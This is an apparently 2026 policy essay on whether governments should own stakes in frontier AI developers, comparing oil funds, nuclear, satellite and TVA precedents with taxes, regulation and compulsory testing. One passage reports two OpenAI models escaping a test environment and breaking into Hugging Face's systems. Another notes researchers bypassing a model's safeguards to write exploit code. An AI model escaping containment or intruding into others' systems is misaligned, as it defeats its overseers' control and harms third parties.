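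Suppose companies explore five blocks at $40 million each, and one contains a field that earns $1 billion. A state with an ordinary 30% share of every block pays $60 million towards exploration and receives $300 million. With a carried interest, the state receives the same $300 million but pays only $12 million, its share of the cost of the successful block, and it would pay nothing if all five blocks were dry.

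The ministry's oil officials wanted a 50% share but were otherwise ready to negotiate. Arve Johnsen, a junior minister, overruled them because he wanted the blocks for a state oil company that did not yet exist. The ministry turned Shell and Esso down in March, on the pretext that a general licensing round was about to begin. In June parliament voted unanimously to create the company, Statoil, and Norway adopted the principle that the state would own half of every new production licence.

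Despite the vote, politicians disagreed about how powerful Statoil should become. In early 1973 it had 14 employees, and a new government doubted that the company could drill in deep and stormy water. The industry minister warned that reserving about 100 blocks for Statoil would give it far too much power over oil policy. One Conservative member of parliament called it a "cuckoo in the nest", growing at the expense of the parents who fed it. Parliament backed the company anyway, though most Conservatives were opposed. Statoil received half of the licence that Shell and Esso had wanted, and the American company Mobil ran the drilling. The licensed blocks contained Statfjord, one of the largest fields in the North Sea.

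Norway later revised the arrangement several times. In 1985 it split the state's share between Statoil and a direct state holding, so that much of the income no longer passed through the company. In 2001 it sold part of the direct holding and listed Statoil on the stock exchange, keeping a majority of its shares. Parliament can now also set the state's share of a licence above or below 50%, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Norway's oil history in 5 minutes*.

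Norway's ownership decisions secured its share of the oil income almost twenty years before it decided how to save the money. Parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996. The fund is now worth more than $2 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*), which is over $350,000 for each Norwegian.

Norway acted too late in 1972 to cover some of its oil. The 50% rule applied only to new licences, so Statoil waited many years for a share of the Ekofisk field, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Participants in Ekofisk*. Norway instead raised money from the older licences through taxes, including a special tax on oil profits that began in 1975.

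Denmark decided at least as early as Norway, but committed itself to much worse terms for the public. It quickly gave one consortium a monopoly over its part of the seabed (World Oil, 2016), and the state took a 20% share in that consortium's fields only in 2012. World Oil attributes some of Norway's success to luck. Denmark had less oil, so better terms would not have produced a fund on Norway's scale.

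Britain created a state company, the British National Oil Corporation, in 1976. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the company's production business in two stages, in 1982 and 1985, so the British public owned a large direct share of the oil for less than a decade. Britain spent its oil revenue through the ordinary budget, which gave the public some of the benefit at the time through lower taxes or higher spending. A fund the size of Norway's would have been worth far less to each person in Britain, which has more than ten times as many people. Both points weaken the common view that Britain failed by comparison with Norway.

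### Alaska's oil money

In 1968, oil companies found the Prudhoe Bay field on land owned by the state of Alaska. The state auctioned drilling leases the next year for $900 million, several times its annual budget, before anyone had built a pipeline to carry the oil. Some Alaskans wanted to save part of the money, but the state spent it within a few years on construction projects, student loans and payments to older residents, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*.

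By 1975 Alaskans were asking where the windfall had gone. Terry Gardiner, a state legislator, asked this in a letter to newspapers, and Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum, describes the letter as a key factor in public support for saving future windfalls. When Alaskans voted on a fund in November 1976, they knew the field was enormous and the pipeline nearly finished, and they had seen how quickly a government could spend a windfall.

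Alaska's voters approved the Permanent Fund by 75,588 to 38,518. The oil companies kept their leases, and the fund received no shares in the companies. It was entitled to at least 25% of the state's royalties, lease payments and similar mineral income. With a royalty of one-eighth, $100 of oil at the well would bring the state $12.50, of which the fund would receive about $3.13.

Legislators deliberately left oil taxes out of the plan. Cole reports in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that John Huber was the only senator who voted to include them. Another senator, Bill Ray, wondered whether Alaskans wanted to lock away money their government needed and then borrow to keep it running. The senate approved the weaker version by 18 votes to 1.

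The first deposit into the Alaska Permanent Fund, in February 1977, was only $734,000. The legislature added $900 million in 1980, the same amount the state had received and spent after the 1969 auction. It also approved a dividend that would have paid long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and residents received $1,000 each in 1982 instead. By April 2026 the fund held $89.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan.

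If Alaska had saved the original $900 million and earned 7% a year, it would have had a little over $40 billion from that money alone by 2026. That figure probably overstates what Alaska lost by waiting. The fund held only bonds until 1983, and a government with such large savings would have been tempted to spend some. The money also paid for roads, buildings and education in a young state that needed them.

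Alaska can't spend the fund's capital without another public vote to amend the constitution, but the legislature can redirect the income by ordinary law. Since the 2019 budget year, the legislature has used the fund's earnings to pay for government services as well as dividends, and by the 2021 budget those earnings supplied more than half of the state's general revenue. Public ownership has lasted for fifty years, but the dividend still depends on the legislature's other priorities.

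### Nuclear material in the United States

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, people knew what nuclear energy could do in war but not how much it would matter in peacetime. Congress admitted in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the civilian effects of nuclear energy "cannot now be determined", and said that the law would have to change from time to time.

The 1946 Act nevertheless gave the government almost complete ownership. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, explains that a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the army's entire nuclear programme. The Commission owned all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could produce enough for a bomb. The Act promised compensation to private owners, but there were hardly any, because the government's wartime project had made nearly all the material. Researchers and doctors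 could obtain small amounts for their work but could not own them.

The US government's monopoly on nuclear material kept it out of private hands in the United States, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from information stolen by spies. American electricity companies could not own reactors or fuel. In 1954 Congress revised the law to let them own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel. The monopoly probably did not delay nuclear power by much. Britain, whose nuclear industry also belonged to the state, opened its first large nuclear power station in 1956, and the United States opened its first in 1957.

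In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel too. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) described government ownership as "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and noted that both parties supported the change. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) preserved all the government's existing powers to regulate nuclear material, and companies still needed the Commission's permission to use the fuel they owned.

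Ending the government's fuel monopoly was fairly easy, though it took 18 years, because companies wanted to buy, no private owner stood to lose, and the government could keep its control over safety. Moving from private to public ownership would have required the government to compensate the owners.

### Comsat and Intelsat

In July 1962 the American telephone company AT&T used its Telstar satellite to relay television across the Atlantic. The next month, Congress passed a law on who should own satellite communications. Congress knew the technology worked, but not whether a worldwide network would make money. Some senators wanted public ownership, because taxpayers had paid for much of the rocket technology and they feared AT&T would get the benefit. They talked for so long that the Senate voted to cut off debate, for the first time since 1927.

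The compromise was a private, for-profit company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved half of its shares for telephone and telegraph companies and offered the rest to other buyers, none of whom could own more than 10%. The telephone and telegraph companies elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's approval.

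When Comsat sold shares in 1964, AT&T bought about 29% of them. That entitled it to the same share of the profits, but no telephone company could vote for more than three directors, a fifth of the board. The president appointed another fifth, although the government owned no shares. Comsat shows that a legislature can limit a dominant company's control without taking away its profits, if it sets the limits before anyone buys shares.

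Comsat then helped set up Intelsat, an international network that began in 1964 and soon had 19 member countries. Comsat managed it and held more than half of the ownership and votes. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced Comsat's control and ended its management role. Governments made the treaty, while the telecommunications organisations they chose owned and operated the satellites. Some people now suggest a similar international body for AI.

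Intelsat succeeded in connecting the world, and had 143 member countries by 1999. But by then it had private competitors, including PanAmSat, which also operated 19 satellites. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) argued that no competitor should still have the privileges of a treaty organisation. The committee also thought that the ownership rules of 1962 had come to burden Comsat by making it harder to raise money.

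Congress could change Comsat by itself because it had reserved the right to amend or repeal the 1962 law. Intelsat was harder to change because other governments had to agree. The committee wrote that the United States could "influence, but not control" Intelsat. The committee's bill therefore denied Intelsat direct access to American customers until it became a private company. The bill became law in 2000. The aerospace company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat that same year, and Intelsat became private in 2001.

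### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Writers who want more public control of AI also cite the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power body that Congress created in 1933 and the federal government still owns. Kim traces it to a dam and factories that the government began at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, and promised a city with a million jobs. Congress refused, which left the site available for the new authority. By 1933 electricity companies had been operating for half a century, so the authority is an example of keeping one public asset and building on it later, rather than of settling ownership early. Gioino notes that the authority's Norris Dam displaced more than 15,000 people, and that tenant farmers and sharecroppers received no compensation.

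### How far the comparison with AI holds

No government in these cases took half of an existing company's shares. Norway claimed the seabed before anyone had found oil there, Alaska owned its land, and the American government had made the nuclear material itself. Congress wrote Comsat's rules before Comsat had any shareholders. Gioino reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this point against Bernie Sanders's plan. This difference makes the Norwegian and Alaskan funds weaker precedents for a compulsory transfer of shares, but not for a fund that buys them.

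An oilfield also can't move, unlike a frontier developer's engineers and model weights. When companies closed their offices in Norway in 1969, the oil stayed there, and other companies could drill for it later. A government could still make it harder for a developer to leave. The 1946 Act banned unauthorised exports of fissionable material, and in 2000 the United States used access to American customers to pressure Intelsat, an organisation it could not command. A developer that moved abroad would presumably still want to sell to Americans.

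Oil is also easier to value than an AI developer. After enough drilling, engineers can estimate how many barrels a field contains, although they can't predict the price. The oil is still there if the people running the field resign, whereas a developer's value depends largely on the staff who will train its next model. If a government received half of a developer and drove away its best engineers, its stake might be worth very little. Comsat is a closer parallel in this respect, since its value depended on skilled people and on competition that nobody could foresee.

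People also remember the successes more than the failures. Few people who argue for a public stake in AI cite Nauru, a Pacific island state that acted early too. It bought control of its phosphate mines soon after independence in 1968 and saved much of the income in trusts, but bad investments and overspending had used up most of the money by the early 2000s.

The Canadian province of Alberta provides a better test because it created an oil fund in the same year as Alaska. It began by saving 30% of its revenue from oil, gas and similar resources, a higher rate than Alaska's minimum and on a broader base. But it did so by ordinary law, and its government halved the rate in 1983 and stopped the deposits in 1987. The fund is now much smaller than Alaska's. Timing can't explain the difference, but Alaska's constitutional protection probably explains part of it.

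### What the cases suggest about timing

The dates give some idea of how early each government acted.

| Case | First clear sign of value | Main ownership decision | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian oil | 1969 | 1972 | 1985 and 2001 |
| Alaskan oil money | 1968 | 1976 | From 2018, earnings also fund the state budget |
| US nuclear material | 1945 for weapons, mid-1950s for power | 1946 | 1954 and 1964 |
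| Satellites | 1962 | 1962 | 1973, 2000 and 2001 |

Norway got better terms on its oil by waiting, so deciding early is not always better. In 1969 the government could not insist on a share, but by early 1972 the companies were offering 30%, and by 1973 the state could take half. Its position improved because the Ekofisk find had shown that the blocks were valuable, and because it still owned the blocks it had not licensed. But by waiting, Norway lost a large part of Ekofisk, which it had licensed before it knew what was there.

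Norway could keep a block for later by refusing to license it. Governments that wait to decide who owns AI are in a different position, because private investors already own the leading developers and buy more shares with every funding round. The nearest equivalent to Norway's unlicensed blocks is whatever governments have not yet given the developers, such as public land for data centres, loan guarantees and large contracts. A government could attach conditions to these now, or hold some back until it knows what it wants in return.

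AI in 2026 is also further along than oil was when Norway claimed the seabed. Anthropic had billions of dollars in quarterly revenue before it listed its shares. It is as if Norway had waited until companies had made the major finds and held the licences for them. A decision now would be early only in the sense that it would come before the much larger profits some people expect.

Alaska offers the best evidence for making a rule before the money arrives. Two-thirds of voters agreed to save royalties the state had barely begun to receive, but legislators would not extend the rule to taxes they wanted for running the government. This supports the idea that people give up future income more easily than income they already depend on. However, voters were persuaded only after the state lost its first $900 million, so Alaska might not have passed the same rule in 1969.

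The nuclear and satellite cases suggest that a government that acts early should expect to get some details wrong. Congress acknowledged in both laws that they might need changes, and it later revised them. Change was easiest where Congress could act alone and buyers were waiting. Intelsat took longer to change because many governments had a say, so an international owner of AI might also be hard to reform.

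In both industries, and in Norway and Britain, the later changes mostly moved assets from public bodies to private owners. Private buyers were willing to pay, whereas a government that wants to take assets from private owners has to find the money or overcome the owners' resistance. This is an argument for an unsure legislature to keep a public share now and sell it if it proves to be a mistake. The argument for keeping public control is weaker, because officials who run an industry may resist giving it up.

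## Could regulation and taxes do the job without changing the owners?

Norway made money from the Ekofisk oilfield through taxes for many years before its state company owned a share of it. The main alternative to public ownership of AI would treat developers the same way, leaving the shares with their current owners while taxing the profits and regulating the dangers. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. He was replying to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who wanted governments to consider nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna accepts that their case is strongest for frontier models, which people could misuse catastrophically. But he expects state-owned developers to be slower and less capable, and he sees little such danger in the thousands of companies that build ordinary products with the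 models. He points out that Taiwan can manage the risks from its chips through export controls and testing standards without nationalising the chipmaker TSMC.

Regulators can only penalise conduct that the rules cover and that somebody sees. Whether regulation is enough for AI depends on how much of a developer's behaviour falls outside the rules or goes unseen.

### When ownership matters

Who owns a company would hardly matter if a government could write rules for every situation and check that the company followed them. The economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz set out in 1987 how demanding the conditions for this are, and real rules and contracts always leave gaps.

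Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and John Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contracts about an asset leave open. Because people anticipate this, ownership also affects what they are willing to invest in.

When one company buys another, the buyer's incentives to invest get stronger, but those of the people it bought get weaker. Suppose a testing company could spend $40 million on tools that work with only one developer's models and would save that developer $60 million. Nobody can describe the tools well enough in advance to put them in a contract. Once the testers have spent the money, the developer can threaten to shut them out of the model. If the testers expect to end up with half of the $60 million, they would lose $10 million overall, so they wouldn't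 build the tools. A merger would remove the threat, and the combined company could build the tools for a gain of $20 million. But the testers would be employees, with less reason to think of better tools because their employer could keep the benefit.

Safety law has the same kind of gaps. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its law can't specify whether a developer should postpone a release because two researchers have noticed something odd that they can't explain. The people the owners have put in charge make that decision. On this theory, the more the law leaves open, the more ownership matters. That doesn't mean the state should be the owner, because a state takeover would also weaken the incentives of the people who build the models. A legislature can also give a regulator discretion to step in when something unexpected happens, which transfers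 part of the owner's power without transferring any shares.

### Safety work that outsiders can't check

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to public services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A government contract can specify how many guards a private prison must employ, but not how well they judge when to use force. The contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it is tempted to hire cheaper and less capable people. It also has a strong incentive to find better methods, if it can get paid for them. A public manager needs official approval for changes and keeps little of the benefit, so he has less reason either to lower quality to save money or to improve anything.

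"The Proper Scope of Government" concludes that the case for public provision is stronger when hidden cost-cutting does a lot of harm and innovation matters little. Private provision looks better when contracts or competition can control the cost-cutting and innovation matters a lot. The theory doesn't clearly favor either for frontier AI, because hidden cost-cutting could do enormous harm but the field also badly needs new safety methods.

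An invented example shows how the two effects can offset each other. An accident with a new model would do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $1 billion. The developer could spend $40 million on staff to read training records and investigate anything strange, which would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. It could also spend $20 million on a new safety technique that would cut the chance by half a point and bring in $30 million of business from customers who want a reliable model.

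| | Cost | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following up strange records | $40 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| New safety technique | $20 million | $35 million | $80 million |

A private owner who considers only profit pays for the new technique and skips the records. A public manager with a fixed budget and no share in the profits might do the opposite, reading the records because that is his job and ignoring the technique because it would bring him trouble and no reward. Each choice gives up a net benefit of $60 million. The public manager's choice is better if the accident would do more than $10 billion of damage, and the private owner's is better if the technique would attract more customers. A public manager under orders to beat a foreign rival might also skip the records.

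Regulation can change the private owner's choice. If courts made the developer pay for more than $4 billion of the damage, following up the records would pay for itself. A regulator could instead fine developers who skip the work. Skipping it gains this developer a net $30 million, so a $300 million fine would deter it if inspectors caught more than one case in ten. The theory's objection to private ownership is therefore serious only where inspectors rarely notice the missing work and the company wouldn't have to pay for most of the damage.

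Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which should raise the chance of noticing problems. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but says that neither company has fully kept it, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a determined company could probably game any risk reports that a law specified. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law but works from a separate one.

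### How state-owned firms have behaved

Most large reviews find that private firms are more efficient. *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter's survey of privatisation research, found private firms more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Governments may sell their most promising companies first, which would exaggerate the difference, though many of the studies try to correct for this. The advantage is much less clear where there is little competition. Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner (2010) combined studies of water supply and rubbish collection and found no systematic saving from private production. Frontier developers compete hard at present, so the general finding probably applies to them better than the one about water and rubbish collection.

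Evidence on safety matters more here than evidence on efficiency, because efficiency is not the main reason people want public control of dangerous technology. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with the same environmental laws. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to break the Clean Air Act, and public water utilities had about 14% more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Regulators were also less likely to punish public offenders. When a public utility is fined, taxpayers or customers pay, and the utility's managers often have political allies.

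The Tennessee Valley Authority is federally owned, so it has no shareholders demanding higher profits. Yet in December 2008 a dyke failed at its Kingston plant in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash sludge, the largest spill of its kind in American history.

Prisons provide some evidence on the other side. In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that privately run federal prisons had more incidents per inmate in most categories of safety and security than comparable government-run prisons. The comparison is imperfect because the private prisons held mainly foreign nationals, but the result is what Hart and his colleagues would have expected.

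Nuclear power may be closer to AI, because an accident could cost far more than the operator is worth. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market and kept any savings. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures improved. Both kinds of owner were mostly private, so her study tests the effect of a stronger profit motive, not of public ownership. The reactors also had resident inspectors from a specialised federal agency, and frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Her result suggests that good inspection can get profit-seeking owners to operate fairly safely, which supports creating such an agency for AI more than it supports trusting the owners without one.

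### A tax that works like a share

A profits tax works much like a non-voting share, so the government can use either to take a larger part of a developer's profits. A developer that earns $10 billion has $7.9 billion left after federal tax, and a public fund with 5% of the shares would be entitled to $395 million of that. The government could collect the same amount by raising the company's tax rate from 21% to just under 25%. By the same arithmetic, Bernie Sanders's 50% stake is equivalent to a tax rate of 60.5%, leaving aside the votes that would come with it.

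The government already has a large claim on developers' profits through the corporate income tax. Investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion were paying for its profits after tax. If the company eventually pays the full 21% rate, those profits are worth about $1.9 trillion before tax, and the government's claim is worth about $400 billion, more than five times the value of a 5% stake. Deductions will make the true figure smaller, and the government can't sell its claim or give it to citizens as shares.

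Taxes and shares differ in who bears the losses. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion this year and will earn either $15 billion or nothing next year. The table compares four ways for the state to claim 20%.

| The state's claim | This year | Next year, if the developer succeeds | Next year, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought at cost | Pays $2 billion | Receives $3 billion | Receives nothing |
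| Tax that refunds losses at once | Pays $2 billion | Receives $3 billion | Receives nothing |
| Ordinary profits tax | Nothing | Receives $1 billion | Receives nothing |
| Shares taken without payment | Nothing | Receives $3 billion | Receives nothing |

A tax with immediate refunds is identical to buying shares, as the economist E. Cary Brown pointed out in 1948. An ordinary tax lets the developer deduct earlier losses from later profits, but the state pays nothing if those profits never come. That protects taxpayers but is hard on new companies. Google can deduct its AI spending from its search profits immediately, while OpenAI has to wait until it makes a profit.

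A developer can also shift its profits to low-tax countries. If a company that earns $10 billion books $4 billion of it in a subsidiary in such a country, a 20% national tax brings in $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion. A shareholder with 20% of the parent company still owns a fifth of everything, wherever the profits are booked. *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, estimated that multinational companies shift over a third of their foreign profits to tax havens. Minimum taxes now limit this to some extent. But shareholders without votes can also lose out, because insiders can pay themselves generously in new shares or keep the profits in the company for decades instead of paying dividends.

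Shareholders generally owe no income tax on a rise in their shares' value until they sell, and Anthropic's founders will probably never owe it on the shares they have pledged to give away. A public stake would rise in value along with the founders' shares, and the fund could sell some of it at any time, even if the company had never made a profit. Congress could come closer to this by taxing very rich shareholders on their gains each year, before they sell, but the IRS would then have to value private companies whose price can double in six months.

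Later politicians could undo either a tax or a public stake. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which reduced the government's claim on corporate profits by two-fifths. A future Congress could sell a public stake just as easily, but the government would receive the sale price. This is an advantage of shares for people who expect AI companies to gain political influence. Higher taxes are simpler for a government that only wants a larger part of the profits and trusts its tax office.

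### Regulating the company, not the model

Most early proposals for AI safety law applied to particular models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead. The law would cover a developer that, for example, spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

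They use California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, to show what can go wrong with a model-based rule. The bill used the same computing threshold that Senate Bill 53 later adopted. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working on a problem for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

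Legislators would have difficulty even defining how much computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or runs that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing that customers use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to design their training to stay just below the legal threshold.

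Regulating the company also brings more of its behaviour under the law. A regulator could ask how a developer protects its research secrets, or how it would detect an employee sabotaging its safety systems, neither of which is a property of a model. Owners make decisions like these by default when the law covers only finished products. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the public and policymakers to learn about dangers early, while experts still disagree about which properties of a model would be alarming.

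A spending threshold has weaknesses too. A small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would fall below it, at least for a while. A large company might move its research into affiliates unless the law counted their spending together. California's Senate Bill 53 combines the two approaches by adding duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same revenue figure. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the draft would require independent verification of the developers it covers, protect whistleblowers and override state safety laws on frontier AI for three years.

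### June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could restrain developers it didn't own. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that let companies volunteer to give officials access to new models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

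Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

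Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey but objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow flaw. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

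In late June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls entirely a few days later. In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with officials on future models. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change", but he set no criteria for deciding whether they have, Spencer Fane notes.

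The government got OpenAI to postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6 just by asking. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that two White House offices wanted the model to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

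A shareholder with 49% of either company could not have done what the government did that month. This is strong evidence that a state can stop a private developer without owning any of it. But officials used an export law, and both companies got the restrictions lifted through private negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. If such orders became routine, they would amount to soft nationalisation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had left the Trump administration by then, found it baffling that officials would cut off close allies from Anthropic's models while loosening controls on chip sales to China.

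The order also restricted only who could use finished models. In July, two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for publishing open models. A ban on releasing the prototype would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not released it.

### The call for compulsory testing

Dario Amodei had asked for compulsory testing by outsiders two days before Lutnick's letter, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He went further on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants Congress to slow it down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

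1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models and audit developers. If the risk was unacceptable, officials could block release, training or internal use through a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with access close to an employee's.
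4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
5. Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

States could set stricter rules in most cases, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January while it improved security and alignment.

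A law like this would answer much of the incomplete-contracts argument for public ownership. Evaluators inside the company would see more of the work that outsiders can't check, and officials could act on dangers that no legislator had foreseen. The power to block a release matters most. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal from earlier that year provides for an evaluator without this power, while Anthropic's would let the government stop or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

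Some critics think Amodei is asking for protection from competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, claims that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with ties to Anthropic and its investors, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would control them. The economist George Stigler argued as early as 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Amodei acknowledged in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, that people accuse Anthropic of this.

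Fixed costs are the simplest way for rules to favour large companies. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate of sales, but 25% for a competitor with revenue of $400 million. An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would protect the smaller firm until it passed that threshold. The waiting period, however, would probably hurt the leaders most, because they have the most capable models and the most to lose if others catch up.

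A leaked draft bill is better evidence for the critics. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a text that would override state laws on disclosure and testing and let companies pay their own evaluators. Critics thought its standard for blocking a model was so high that nobody would ever block one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. A company may sincerely want regulation and still try to write rules that suit it, so legislators should judge a bill by its text, not by the reputation of the company that drafted it.

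Others say the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports compulsory testing but doubts that the tests would have consequences. Developers disagree about how much supervision they want. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the stockbrokers' body enforces federal law under a government agency, and that AI has no such law or agency.

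Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Congress would still have to find people to enforce it. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warned that staff cuts had already removed decades of cybersecurity expertise from the government. SmarterX, an AI education company, notes that the people able to audit a frontier developer are the same people developers pay enormous sums to build models. A government that bought the developers would also have to keep those people, probably on public salaries.

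## How would a public financial stake work?

The mildest change to the ownership of AI developers would be to give the public some of their shares and leave the companies under private management. Four American plans for public or charitable stakes were under discussion in 2026, ranging from a few per cent of one company to half of an industry. The plans also differed on who would vote the shares and whether citizens would receive any money.

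### Where the shares come from

A company can create a public stake by issuing new shares to a public fund. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage. If the company has N shares and issues n new ones, the fund owns n/(N + n) of the company. To give the fund a fraction s, the company must issue N × s/(1 − s) new shares.

To give the government a 5% stake, a company would issue one new share for every 19 existing ones, so a company with 950 shares would issue 50. For a 50% stake, it would have to issue as many shares as it already has. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. If it created only 50, the government would own a third.

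The new shares bring in no money, so the value of the company is spread over more shares. If nothing else changed, an investor with $1,000 in the company would have $950 after a 5% transfer and $500 after a 50% transfer. Founders and pension savers would lose the same proportion. If the founders gave away shares they already owned, as Anthropic's have promised to do, they alone would bear the cost.

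### The Intel stake

The federal government already holds a similar stake in the chipmaker Intel. It invested $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to IANS (2026), and received about a tenth of the shares. The money came from funds Congress had provided to support the chip industry, and Intel had expected to receive much of it as grants. Because the administration exchanged the grants for shares, it needed no new law or spending, as the blog post *Wind of Change* points out.

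The government paid $20.47 a share, which implies about 435 million shares. The same post gives a price of around $120 in June 2026, which made the stake worth $52 billion and gave taxpayers a gain of about $43 billion on paper. That gain helps explain why politicians became interested in buying more, though one successful purchase is weak evidence that governments choose shares well.

Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board and votes with the board on most matters, so its stake is almost entirely financial. The deal did not provide for payments to citizens. The gain belongs to the Treasury, which would have to sell shares to spend it.

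The government's stake in Intel is a weaker precedent for frontier developers because Intel got something in return. American Action Forum counts more than a dozen companies in which the Trump administration has taken shares, either under laws on defence production and chip subsidies or by converting government loans. A company that needs a loan has a reason to accept such terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from private investors, so the government has few grants or loans to convert into shares.

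### Half of every large AI company

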